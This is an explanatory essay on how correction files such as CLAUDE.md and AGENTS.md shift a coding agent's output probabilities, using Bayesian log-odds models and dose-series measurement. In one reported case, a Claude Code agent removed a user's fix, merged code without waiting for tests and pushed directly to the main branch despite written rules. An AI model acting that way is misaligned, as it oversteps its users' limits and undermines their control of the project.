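# Do correction files change a language model's behaviour gradually or at a threshold?

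## What a correction file does to a model, and what "threshold" can mean

A correction file is a text file of past corrections that an AI agent reads at the start of each session. The agent is a language model (a program that continues text) with tools for opening files, running commands and editing code. Corrections don't carry over from one session to the next, so users usually record them in this file. The file leaves the model itself unchanged and can only affect how likely the model is to produce each output. The open question is whether these probabilities change gradually as corrections accumulate or stay the same and then change suddenly, and whether anyone can predict the point at which a sudden change would happen.

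### The files and what people write in them

Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, has two such stores. According to its maker, Anthropic, people write the first, CLAUDE.md, and the agent writes the second, its "auto memory", from users' corrections. The software loads both at the start of every conversation. Anthropic advises adding to CLAUDE.md when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, or when a user types a correction that they already typed last session. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, its agent Codex similarly reads its instruction files once per run, before any work, and joins them into one text. Anthropic describes the contents of Claude Code's stores as "context, not enforced configuration", so the agent can fail to follow them. For users who need to be certain that an action is blocked, Anthropic recommends hooks, small programs that run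 at fixed moments whatever the model writes.

An entry, meaning one correction in the file, can take quite different forms:

- A directive is an entry written as an instruction. One of Anthropic's samples reads "Run npm test before committing".
- An incident report gives the history along with the rule. In mpt.solutions' *Your Agent's Compliments Are a Confession*, lesson 19 of a numbered list records that on 29 April 2026 two test imports of a publishing script set the script running and sent duplicate posts to LinkedIn and X. The rule: check such scripts with a dry run or by reading them, and never import them.
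- A wrong/right pair puts bad and good output side by side. GitHub's *How to write a great agents.md* contrasts a function named `get(x)`, which has no error handling, with `fetchUserById(id)`, which raises an error if the id is missing.

Real entries often mix these. *Why Your AI Agent Keeps Making the Same Mistakes* describes an agent that guessed people's full names from their email addresses. The entry written to correct this contains a rule (look names up), a reason (a wrong name in a meeting brief destroys credibility) and a procedure that ends with showing the raw address if every lookup fails.

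Instruction files, the broader category that includes correction files, are common in projects where agents already work. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, sampled 1,000 GitHub code projects to which agents had submitted changes, and found an instruction file in 66.2% of the more popular projects and 50.2% of the less popular ones. Many of these files hold build commands and project descriptions as well as corrections, so the percentages don't measure how common correction files are in the strict sense. It is less clear how much the files grow. *Agent READMEs* (2025), which covers 2,303 files from 1,925 projects, describes them as actively maintained, and Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, summarise earlier work as showing that they grow through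 small edits. But 40.4% of the files whose history Shanto and colleagues analysed have only one recorded modification. A file with dozens of entries on a single behaviour is probably unusual.

The length of a correction file is a poor guide to how strongly it pushes a model towards any one behaviour, because a 300-line file can contain only one entry about that behaviour. The relevant quantity is the dose, which is the number of entries or examples in the context that ask for or illustrate the target behaviour.

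### When notes pile up and the behaviour stays the same

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Memory Isn't Learning*, describes the best-known kind of complaint about these files in unusual detail. He was building an app with Claude Code that needed a function to mark scheduled concerts as live at their start time. The function did nothing because it expected dates in a format that the database driver did not return, so he fixed it. The next day Claude wrote a companion function with the same fault and, in the same change, removed the fix from the original. Meiklejohn added a rule to CLAUDE.md about checking how code runs as well as how it reads, but a few days later the first function was failing silently again. In a separate incident, Claude merged a change without waiting for the automatic tests, then pushed another straight to the main branch. By late March 2026, his CLAUDE.md had passed 500 lines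 and the agent's own memory held notes such as "Never push directly to main", but he said the memory had prevented zero mistakes.

This is weaker evidence about dose than it sounds. Claude had saved no note after the earlier incident, so the dose from its memory was zero when it skipped the tests. The concert function's last failure came from a faulty repair that, by his account, was made before the new rule. Many of the 500 lines concern unrelated mistakes (database triggers, timestamps, server restarts), and he says the agent often failed in ways that no rule covered. He could also see only the failures, because a session in which a note prevented a mistake looks like any other session. His observation that an agent can break a rule it has available still holds.

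Hashimoto (2026), in *My AI Adoption Journey*, had the opposite experience. Each line in the AGENTS.md of his project Ghostty responds to something an agent did badly, and he writes that the file "almost completely resolved them all". The person who wrote the name-guessing entry likewise found that corrections became rarer, until most sessions needed none. Nobody in these three cases counted anything. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured compliance, the share of applicable cases in which the agent does what an entry asks. Compliance was 31.6% without any rules and 55.0% with all of them in view, which is compatible with both Hashimoto's experience and Meiklejohn's.

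### How added text changes the next output

A language model uses its context, which is all the text it can see when producing its next output, to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Google's *Introduction to Large Language Models* gives the example "When I hear rain on my roof, I _______ in my kitchen." The Japanese edition, *大規模言語モデルの概要*, lists the probabilities in the middle column below. The right-hand column shows invented figures for how they might change if the sentence "I have a cold and want something hot to drink" came first.

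| Continuation | Google's example | With the added sentence (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| cook soup | 9.4% | 12% |
| warm up a kettle | 5.2% | 30% |
| cower | 3.6% | 1% |
| nap | 2.5% | 2% |
| relax | 2.2% | 2% |
| everything else | 77.1% | 53% |

The added sentence makes the kettle a much better fit as a continuation and soup a slightly better one, though it contains no order to warm a kettle. The other continuations lose some of their share of the probability. An entry in a correction file also works by changing how well each continuation fits, whether the entry is an order, a story or an example.

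Software around the model then has to pick. It can take the likeliest continuation every time, or it can sample, which means drawing at random so that likelier continuations come up more often. It appends the result to the context and the computation starts again. An agent's action, such as a command with its arguments, usually takes many tokens, and its probability is a product:

P(whole output) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

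Each factor is conditioned on the context, including the correction file. The probability p of the target behaviour is the sum of these products over all the outputs that count as that behaviour. For example, many different outputs count as running the tests first.

A correction file doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. When text in a model's context changes its outputs without changing its weights, this is called in-context learning. Organisations have built procedures on it. In GitHub's *CorrectionOps*, for example, a workflow stores its predictions, compares them with what people later decided, and proposes edits to an instruction file instead of retraining the model.

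The claim here is that more text pointing one way shifts the distribution of a model's outputs that way. The weak form of the claim, that text in the context can change the probabilities, is hardly in doubt. It is much less obvious how much each further entry changes them, and whether the tenth entry has an effect similar to the second's.

### Log-odds

Percentages are an awkward scale for this because they cannot go below 0 or above 100. The log-odds of a behaviour are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not.

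| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +4.60 |

The log-odds rise by nearly equal steps from row to row, about 2.4, 2.2, 2.2 and 2.4, while the probabilities rise by 9, 40, 40 and 9 percentage points. An entry that adds a little over 2 to the log-odds is therefore much harder to notice when the behaviour is rare than when it already occurs about half the time. In the kettle example, the log-odds rose by about 2, from −2.90 to −0.85.

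If every entry adds the same amount to the log-odds, the probability follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, steeply in the middle, and levelling off at the end. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability as evidence comes in, is one reason to expect roughly this pattern. The crossover point, N*, is the dose at which the log-odds reach 0 and the behaviour becomes as likely as not.

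Log-odds are easy to confuse with the "logprob" that some model interfaces report for each token. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* defines a logprob as the natural logarithm of the probability itself. A probability of 50% has a logprob of −0.69 and log-odds of 0.

### Four things that people call a threshold

The claim that an agent "suddenly got it" after the fifth correction may mean several things. The figures below are invented. In the top row, each entry adds 1.5 to the log-odds.

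| Entries in the file | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep rise | 1% | 5% | 18% | 50% | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| Jump | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Steep rise, with a pass mark of 80% | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |

A steep rise is a large change in probability that passes through intermediate values over a few entries. It looks abrupt if the file is checked only at two entries and again at five, even though no single entry accounts for the whole change.

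In a jump, the model's behaviour skips the intermediate values, and adding one entry causes nearly all of the change. If the jump comes at the fourth entry, the cause may be that particular entry, perhaps because it is the first clear one, and the number of entries may matter little. Testing the same entries in a different order would show whether the jump depends on that entry or on the number of entries.

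The observer sets the pass mark in the bottom row. The probabilities are the same as in the steep rise, but each result is scored as one of two values. Software can impose a similar cutoff. If it always picks the likelier of two continuations, one whose probability rises from 49% to 51% goes from never appearing to always appearing, although the model's probabilities have hardly changed. Loading limits create another cutoff outside the model. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25KB of the index to its auto memory, whichever comes first, and Codex by default stops adding instruction files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB. Text beyond such a limit is not in the context at the start, so its dose there is zero however many entries it contains.

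The claim that a system has two stable states is stronger than any of these. Such a system settles into one of two behaviours depending on where it started, and if a push moves it to the other, it stays there after the push is removed. The test is to add entries until the behaviour changes, then delete them and see whether it changes back at the same number of entries. If only people edit the file, the behaviour should change back at the same number, because each session starts with the same weights and the file's current text. The new behaviour could persist after the deletions only if something else carried over, such as the agent's earlier actions in a long session or notes it wrote for itself.

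### What whole entries allow anyone to test

"Gradual" suggests continuity, meaning a curve without breaks. No experiment on a correction file can establish that, because entries come in whole numbers, and both a smooth curve and a broken one can pass through any finite set of measured points. Splitting the entries into sentences or words allows finer steps, but no step can be smaller than one token.

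We can still measure how much the next entry changes the log-odds and check whether the earlier changes predict it. In the steep-rise row, each entry changes the log-odds by 1.5, so someone who had measured only up to two entries could have forecast the crossover at three. In the jump row, the first four changes are about 0, 0.7, 0 and 7.4, and no reasonable extrapolation from the first three would predict the fourth.

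The difference affects how much whoever maintains the file can learn from a spot check. Suppose they run 20 test sessions after each new entry. On the steep rise, with one entry in the file, there is about a 36% chance that none of the 20 sessions would show the behaviour (0.95 to the power of 20). With two entries that chance drops to about 2%, so the check would very likely give warning while the behaviour is still in the minority. On the jump row, even an exact reading of 2% at three entries would give no hint of 97% at four. Somebody waiting for a correction to take hold might give up one entry too soon. A maintainer could also miss an unwanted side effect. Entries that each urge the agent to ask before acting could leave it asking about everything, even though the last check before that happened looked fine.

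## Why gradual evidence can produce a sudden-looking change

In the steep-rise example, every entry added the same amount to the log-odds. Those figures were invented, but a well-studied pattern suggests that a real model's log-odds add up in roughly this way. The model's predictions often resemble the results of using Bayes' rule to infer what kind of text it is continuing.

### Inferring the pattern behind a text

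For two competing explanations, A and B, Bayes' rule is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under explanation A ÷ its probability under explanation B)

Suppose that one software project in 400 requires developers to run tests before every commit, and that a complaint about skipped tests is three times as likely to appear in such a project's notes as in another's. Before anyone reads the notes, the odds that the project has this requirement are 1 to 399. Each independent complaint triples the odds, so the first makes them 3 to 399 and the second 9 to 399. The first complaint raises the probability from 0.25% to 0.75%, a change too small to notice, while the sixth raises it from 38% to 65%.

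Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, and the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them as the first to do so. They note that a document usually follows a pattern, such as the order in which short biographies give name, nationality and occupation. To predict the next word well, a model must infer this hidden pattern, which they call a latent concept. If a prompt then reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", the same ability makes "Polish" the most likely continuation, even though no biography is written that way.

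In their account, the probability of an output is a weighted average over the possible concepts:

p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

With n examples in the prompt, a rival concept's weight relative to the right one changes by a factor of e^(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially, and eventually one concept accounts for nearly all of the weighted average. Xie and colleagues proved this for an artificial world in which simple random processes generate all documents and the model has learned their statistics perfectly. The proof also requires that each example add more information than is lost by joining unrelated examples, and that the concepts be distinct, as they are if they form a discrete list. Nobody has shown that these conditions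 hold for a commercial model reading a correction file. Saying that a model "infers" a pattern therefore means only that its output probabilities change as they would if it did.

### The log-odds formula

The simplest case has two patterns, one in which the agent shows the target behaviour and one in which it doesn't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications in Bayes' rule into additions. If b is the log-odds with no entries in the file, and each entry adds the same amount γ, the log-odds after N entries are b + γN.

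Measured models depart from this in one respect, which is that later examples add less than earlier ones. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allow for it with a discount α between 0 and 1:

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The second line is the sigmoid function, which converts log-odds back into a probability. Setting the log-odds to 0 gives the crossover point:

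N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

This requires a negative b and a positive γ. If b is positive, the agent already shows the behaviour more than half the time without the file. The first entry adds γ, since 1 raised to any power is 1. With α = 0 every entry counts in full, and with α = 0.5 a hundred entries count as much as ten would at full weight.

The formula is Bayes' rule for two patterns plus an empirical adjustment, the discount. Earlier experiments had found that a model's gain from the n-th example falls off roughly as a power law, A/n^α. Adding up the first N gains gives approximately A/(1−α) × N^(1−α), and γ stands for the constant A/(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues took this step from Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues' *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). Some discount would make sense in a correction file anyway, because five entries about the same mistake partly repeat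 one another.

An intermediate equation in Bigelow and colleagues (Eq. 5) puts a minus sign before the log-odds, which under the usual definition of the sigmoid would make the behaviour rarer as examples accumulate. Their final model and crossover formula (Eqs. 9 and 10) have the sign used here, along with a term for direct changes to the model's internal activations, which a text file can't make. The formula also equates the probability of the behaviour with the weight of the pattern, which is right only if the agent always shows the behaviour under the target pattern and never otherwise. If the agent ran the tests in 90% of sessions under the target pattern and in 5% under the other, the curve would rise from near 5% and level off at 90%, however many entries followed.

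### One formula, three speeds

Take b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the log-odds are −6 plus the square root of N.

| Entries | 0 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 49 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability | 0.2% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 98.2% |

Even where the curve is steepest, one more entry adds only about 2 percentage points to the probability. Checking at 9 entries and again at 64 would still make the change look abrupt. The 36th entry adds 0.08 to the log-odds, less than a tenth of what the first entry added, but it changes the probability about five times as much because the odds are nearly even by then.

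Setting α to 0 removes the discount and moves the crossover from 36 entries to 6. The rise from 0.2% to 88.1%, which took 64 entries with the discount, now takes eight. The sixth entry alone raises the probability from 26.9% to 50%, and the slope at the crossover is 25 percentage points per entry. Raising γ from 1 to 12 as well makes a single entry move the log-odds from −6 to +6, so the probability jumps from 0.2% to 99.8%. All three cases use the same rule for combining evidence and differ only in the discount and the strength of the entries.

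The formula also limits how sharply behaviour can change late in a long file. At the crossover the slope, in probability per entry, is (1−α) × (−b) / (4N*), so for a given starting point and discount, a later crossover is more gradual. For a behaviour to cross at the 36th entry at a rate of 25 percentage points per entry, even with no discount, b would have to be −36, which is a starting probability of about 2 in 10 quadrillion. So if one entry among dozens flips an agent's behaviour, that entry probably differed from the others.

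### What a logarithmic axis does to the curve

Graphs of in-context learning can have a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each doubling of the number of examples takes up the same width. Here is the 36-entry example again, sampled at points evenly spaced on such an axis.

| Entries | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 4.0% | 11.9% | 41.5% | 88.1% | 99.5% |

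On a logarithmic axis, the first 16 entries fill more than half the width, and the line stays near the bottom. It then climbs 76 points in the next two doublings. On an ordinary axis running to 128, the first 16 entries would take up an eighth of the width, and the climb would look like a long slope. Bigelow and colleagues point out that a logarithmic plot should also show a sudden trend, and suggest that this helps to explain earlier results. They plot their own results against N^(1−α), which makes the S-shaped curve symmetrical.

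On a logarithmic axis, the steepness at the crossover depends on b and α but not on γ, so making every entry weaker moves the curve to the right without changing its shape. A behaviour that crosses at 36 entries and one that crosses at 360 can therefore look equally abrupt on such a graph, though the second changes a tenth as fast per entry. Anyone forecasting from a published graph has to convert the axis back to single entries first.

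### Estimating a rate instead of choosing a pattern

So far the model has been choosing between two patterns. It could instead be estimating a rate, as someone does who wants to know how often a bent coin lands heads. The usual starting point for this kind of inference is a Beta distribution, which works like a stock of imaginary earlier cases. A Beta(1,9) prior counts as one earlier case with the target behaviour and nine without it. After n real cases, all showing the behaviour, the probability that the next one will is

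p = (1 + n) / (10 + n)

| Cases seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 18.2% | 25% | 35.7% | 50% | 65.4% | 78.6% | 87.8% |

The first case adds 8 percentage points, the second 7, and the ninth fewer than 3. With any single Beta prior, the curve always bends downwards, so it has no slow start or steep middle. In this example the log-odds equal ln((1 + n)/9), so they rise with the logarithm of the number of cases, and the same curve plotted against the logarithm of 1 + n is part of an S as well. An S on a logarithmic axis is therefore not evidence that a model is choosing between patterns, though a slow start on an ordinary axis is some evidence of it.

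An estimated rate can change quickly when the prior is weak. Dalal and Misra (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, calculated what should happen when a prompt replaces a familiar label with one that rarely appeared in that position in the model's training data. They compared two priors that both gave the new label a starting probability of 3.2%. When the prior carried as much weight as 0.31 examples, one example raised the new label's probability to 77.1% and three raised it to 90.9%. When the prior carried as much weight as 3.1 examples, one example raised it to 26.8% and three raised it to 50.8%. They argue that larger models have the weaker kind of prior for any two labels, which would explain why these models learn changed labels more readily. They chose the numbers by hand to illustrate the argument and did not measure them in a model. The calculation does show that predicting the probability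 after an example requires knowing the strength of the prior as well as the starting probability.

*BayesBench* (2026) tested the rate case on models by showing them up to 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The ideal estimate after each flip was (1 + heads) / (2 + flips). Most models' estimates moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 100%. If that overconfidence carries over to other tasks, larger models would change faster than a careful estimate of the rate would justify.

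The evidence in a correction file can build up in equal or even shrinking steps while the model's behaviour changes steeply, and a single strong entry can produce a jump by the same rule. The question of whether correction files work gradually or at a threshold is therefore badly posed. It is more useful to ask how unlikely the behaviour was at the start, how much evidence an entry adds, and how quickly that amount shrinks as entries accumulate.

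### Models that fail the Bayesian tests

The argument so far assumes that language models follow Bayes' rule, but there is good evidence that they don't follow it exactly. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a consequence of the rule called the martingale property. For example, suppose a model has seen results from 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial. It can predict the next patient's result directly, or it can first invent results for several more patients and make its prediction after reading them. Invented results contain no new information about the drug, so a Bayesian predictor's direct prediction would equal the average of its predictions over many sets of invented results.

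Falck and colleagues gave models 50 coin flips and had them generate more. When generating 25 more flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model, with GPT-4 the main exception. When generating 100, they left that range more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, the main test showed clear violations in every model except GPT-3.5. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a small made-up medical task. As data accumulated, uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. The researchers concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian, but noted that they had deliberately used small synthetic datasets.

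Failing the martingale test seems to rule out exact Bayesian inference. But the S-curve requires only that entries push the log-odds in one direction by similar or steadily shrinking amounts, which a system can do while failing the test. Order is a bigger problem for the formula, which includes only the number of entries because a Bayesian who treats them as interchangeable reaches the same answer in any order. In a real model, two files with the same entries in a different order may give different probabilities.

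Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction, and measure how many extra bits a model needs to encode the next symbol compared with an ideal Bayesian predictor. After 256 coin-flip symbols, Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.020 extra bits and the 14B version needed 0.011, with a small allowance for uniform guessing mixed into the models' predictions. By an inequality in the same paper, a gap of 0.020 bits would still allow predictions from two orderings of the same evidence to differ by about 17 percentage points (root mean square), though the actual differences may be much smaller. The gap was also larger with less data. When Qwen2.5-7B had to continue a series of number pairs, it was 0.388 bits after 25 pairs and 0.131 after 100. Few correction files have even 25 entries about one behaviour, so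 the figures for short prompts matter more here.

The objection may also be weak because generating random numbers is an odd task for a language model. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the martingale test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its previous answers in view, and recorded the exact probability of each option. The average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers, then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers into the prompt first removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues caution that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. If the first few entries in a correction file behave like those first few answers, a Bayesian forecast is least reliable for those entries.

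*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) attributes most departures from Bayes' rule on coin flips to poor starting assumptions and finds the updates broadly sound. The main source of error in the formula would then be b, which we can measure by running the agent without the entries. The overconfidence in *BayesBench* suggests that the updates aren't always reliable either.

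### What scaling laws add

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, made the Bayesian account compete with other curves. A scaling law, in this setting, is a formula that predicts how likely the right response is after n examples. Theirs can be rearranged as a weighted average of two probabilities:

p = w × P⁺ + (1 − w) × P⁻

log-odds of w = ln(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + K × n × ln(P⁺/P⁻)

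Here w is the weight of the target pattern, P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of the response under the target pattern and the alternative, ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the starting weights of the two patterns, and K adjusts for how much an example teaches. This is the two-pattern formula without a discount and with a floor and a ceiling on the behaviour.

The Bayesian law was first tested on small models trained on artificial text. Each law was fitted to the first 5% of a curve and used to predict the rest. The Bayesian law's average error, as a fraction of the mean probability, was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best competitor, a power law. K also tended to be larger when each example was longer, which fits the idea that more informative examples count for more.

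On seven real models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the advantage disappeared. The average errors of all four laws, now fitted to whole curves, were between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners. One of the competing laws was a logistic curve in the logarithm of n, close to the shape a rate-estimating learner produces. So the results also don't settle whether real models choose between patterns or estimate rates, a difference that matters most for the first few entries.

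Their comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B bears more directly on corrections. One was the base model, and the other had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and avoid harmful ones. In the fitted law, tuning lowered the starting weight of the unwanted behaviours, but enough examples still brought them back. If the same applies to habits that a correction file tries to change, training that discourages a behaviour lowers b and moves the crossover to a higher dose, but does not remove the crossover.

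## How to measure the shift

The most direct way to find b, γ and α for a given model and file is a dose series. The agent does the same task many times with 0, 1, 2 and more entries in the file, and the experimenter records how often the target behaviour occurs at each dose. Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) studied a different subject in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, but they used many of the controls that a dose series needs. They asked four models how strongly they would favour each of two patients for treatment, added one sentence about the patients' backgrounds, and measured how far the answers moved.

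### A dose series, step by step

1. Choose one behaviour that a log can show. "Is careful about tests" requires a judgement, while "runs the test command before its first commit" does not. Decide in advance which sessions are applicable cases (here, those in which the agent commits anything) and how to score awkward ones, such as a test run that crashes.
2. Choose the doses, including zero. A first pass might use 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 entries. If the behaviour goes from rare to common between two of these, test every whole number in between, because a gap of four entries can't separate a steep rise from a jump.
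3. Hold the file's length constant. Give the file 12 slots and fill the unused ones with neutral entries of similar length, for instance about how to name image files. Otherwise a higher dose also means a longer file, and either could cause the change. Run the agent with no file at all too. If the all-neutral file gives a different result, the filler isn't neutral. Gibson and colleagues ran three controls of this kind (an irrelevant fact about case numbers, a sentence saying that there was no further clinical information, and a word-for-word repeat of the question) and found no statistically relevant drift.
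4. Draw several different sets of entries, say five, from a larger pool. With only one set, the effect of the number of entries is impossible to separate from the effect of one strong entry.
5. Randomise the order. For each set, draw lots for the order in which the entries go in and for the slot that each one takes. Within a set, add an entry by replacing the neutral one in its slot, so that nothing else in the file moves.
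6. Repeat each cell, meaning one set at one dose, in fresh sessions, because even two identical runs can disagree. Gibson and colleagues used 20 runs per cell. Shuffle the order in which the cells run, so that an unannounced model update can't fall only on the high doses.
7. Report the count and a 95% interval for every cell as well as the percentage.

With five sets, six doses and 20 sessions for each combination, one task takes 600 sessions, and the measurement is still coarse. Near a probability of 50%, the difference between two neighbouring doses, with 20 sessions at each, is uncertain by about ±1.2 log-odds, and each entry in the steep-rise example added only 1.5. Gibson and colleagues chose 20 runs because their main measure was the average movement in a stated probability, which varied little between runs. They note that estimating precisely how often an answer flips would have needed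 an impractical number of runs.

It also helps to run a mirrored version of the file, with the instructions reversed, because a file full of entries about tests might make an agent mention tests more often regardless of the instructions. When Gibson and colleagues swapped the descriptions of the two patients, the models' answers tended to move towards the other patient, so the content of the sentence mattered more than the patient's position in the list. Bigelow and colleagues used a similar safeguard in their test of up to 128 examples. "Yes" fitted the target personality for half of their statements and "No" for the other half, so a general drift towards "Yes" would not have looked like learning.

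### Reading probabilities or counting outcomes

Bigelow and colleagues read the probabilities of the "Yes" and "No" tokens directly from the model instead of counting answers. This method is far more sensitive when a behaviour is rare. A single reading can show a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, while sampling takes about 3,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing a 0.1% behaviour even once.

First-token probabilities may not match the answer a model would actually write. A model may open with a preamble or a refusal, and the relative chances of "Yes" and "No" as its first word then reveal little about its reply. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented the written answers of instruction-tuned models, especially on sensitive topics where refusal is likely. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma-7b-Inst scored 30.2% on a multiple-choice exam when graded on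 its first token and 50.8% when graded on its written answer. Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 scored 53.2% and 53.6%, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) found that log-probabilities separated plausible events from implausible ones even in models whose prompted answers were no better than chance. That is a good reason to use probabilities to find out what a model has learned. But the target behaviour in a correction file is something the agent does, so when probabilities and counts of actual outputs disagree, the counts should take priority. Where probabilities are available, a sensible compromise is to read them at every dose and check them against counted outputs at two or three doses.

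Models that reason before answering usually leave no choice but to count. Such a model first writes a passage of reasoning, r, and then acts. The probability of the behaviour is an average over all the passages it might have written:

p = sum over r of P(r | context) × P(behaviour | context, r)

Suppose that 60% of the possible passages of reasoning conclude that the agent should run the tests, and that the agent nearly always follows its conclusion. After any one passage, the probability of the test command will be close to either 0 or 100%, so a single passage can't reveal the 60% average. The only practical way to estimate that average is to have the model reason from scratch many times and count how often it runs the tests.

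Closed interfaces often do not return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for them unless reasoning effort is set to "none", which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do support it, but a measurement taken with reasoning off may not apply to an agent that works with reasoning on. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets programs written for OpenAI's models call Claude. It returns one output per call and ignores requests for log-probabilities, as well as the "seed" setting that some services offer to make random draws repeatable. Because the interface ignores most unsupported settings silently, a script that requests log-probabilities will run without an error and receive none.

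### Three ways to make a gradual change look sudden

Recording only the most likely answer creates the 50% cutoff described earlier. A low temperature has a milder version of this effect, because temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. In a choice between two tokens, sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds by T. At a temperature of 0.25, a 60% option comes up 84% of the time, and each entry in the correction file appears to have four times its real effect on the log-odds. At temperature 0, the most likely token always wins. If the working agent runs at temperature 0, its users do get an abrupt change, so a test should use the same setting. Some models may not allow low temperatures. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of the compatibility page, says that Claude 4.7 and later models reject any value below 1, though the English edition doesn't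 mention this.

A pass mark can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose a second model scores each session for carefulness from 0 to 10, and each entry raises the average score by half a point, from 6 with no entries to 8 with four. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the pass mark is 7, the pass rate rises from 2% to 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form of the pass rate as A = P(Z > τ), where Z is the underlying score and τ is the pass mark. The less the scores vary around the average, the more abruptly the pass rate changes, and with no variation it jumps from 0 to 100%. Reporting the average score next to the pass rate avoids this problem. Gibson and colleagues reported both kinds of measure, and describe the share of answers that crossed 50% as easier to read but "threshold-sensitive".

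The third way is to require success at every step. If an agent has to follow a rule 50 times in a session and the steps are independent, the chance of a perfect session is the probability of success at each step raised to the power of 50.

| Success at each step | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 steps succeed | 0.5% | 7.7% | 36% | 61% | 95% |

Converting the results to log-odds doesn't remove this artefact. Moving from 90% to 99% at each step adds 2.4 to the log-odds of following the rule once, but 5.7 to the log-odds of a perfect session. The artefact also moves the crossover point, since the chance of a perfect session reaches 50% only when each step succeeds 98.6% of the time. If each entry adds 1.5 to the log-odds of a single step, perfect sessions reach 50% almost three entries after single steps do. Real steps are rarely independent. An agent that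 has overlooked a rule once may well overlook it again in the same session, which would make perfect sessions more common than in the table.

Researchers first argued about these artefacts in connection with model size. Several teams had reported "emergent abilities", which smaller models lack and which seem to appear suddenly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that the suddenness came mainly from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, over 92% of the claimed cases appeared under one of two measures. One gives credit only if the model rates the correct option likeliest, and the other only if the whole output matches the target exactly. GPT-3 models seemed to acquire four-digit addition suddenly under exact scoring, but improved smoothly when the researchers counted wrong tokens in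 the same outputs. Having too few test questions also made the change look more sudden. With more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

Later replies have limited this explanation without overturning it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked performance on two multiple-choice exams during training, using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). Both still showed a tipping point once the model's prediction error on its training text fell far enough. By contrast, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis of leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the classic sharp transition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)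 still describes the suddenness as contested.

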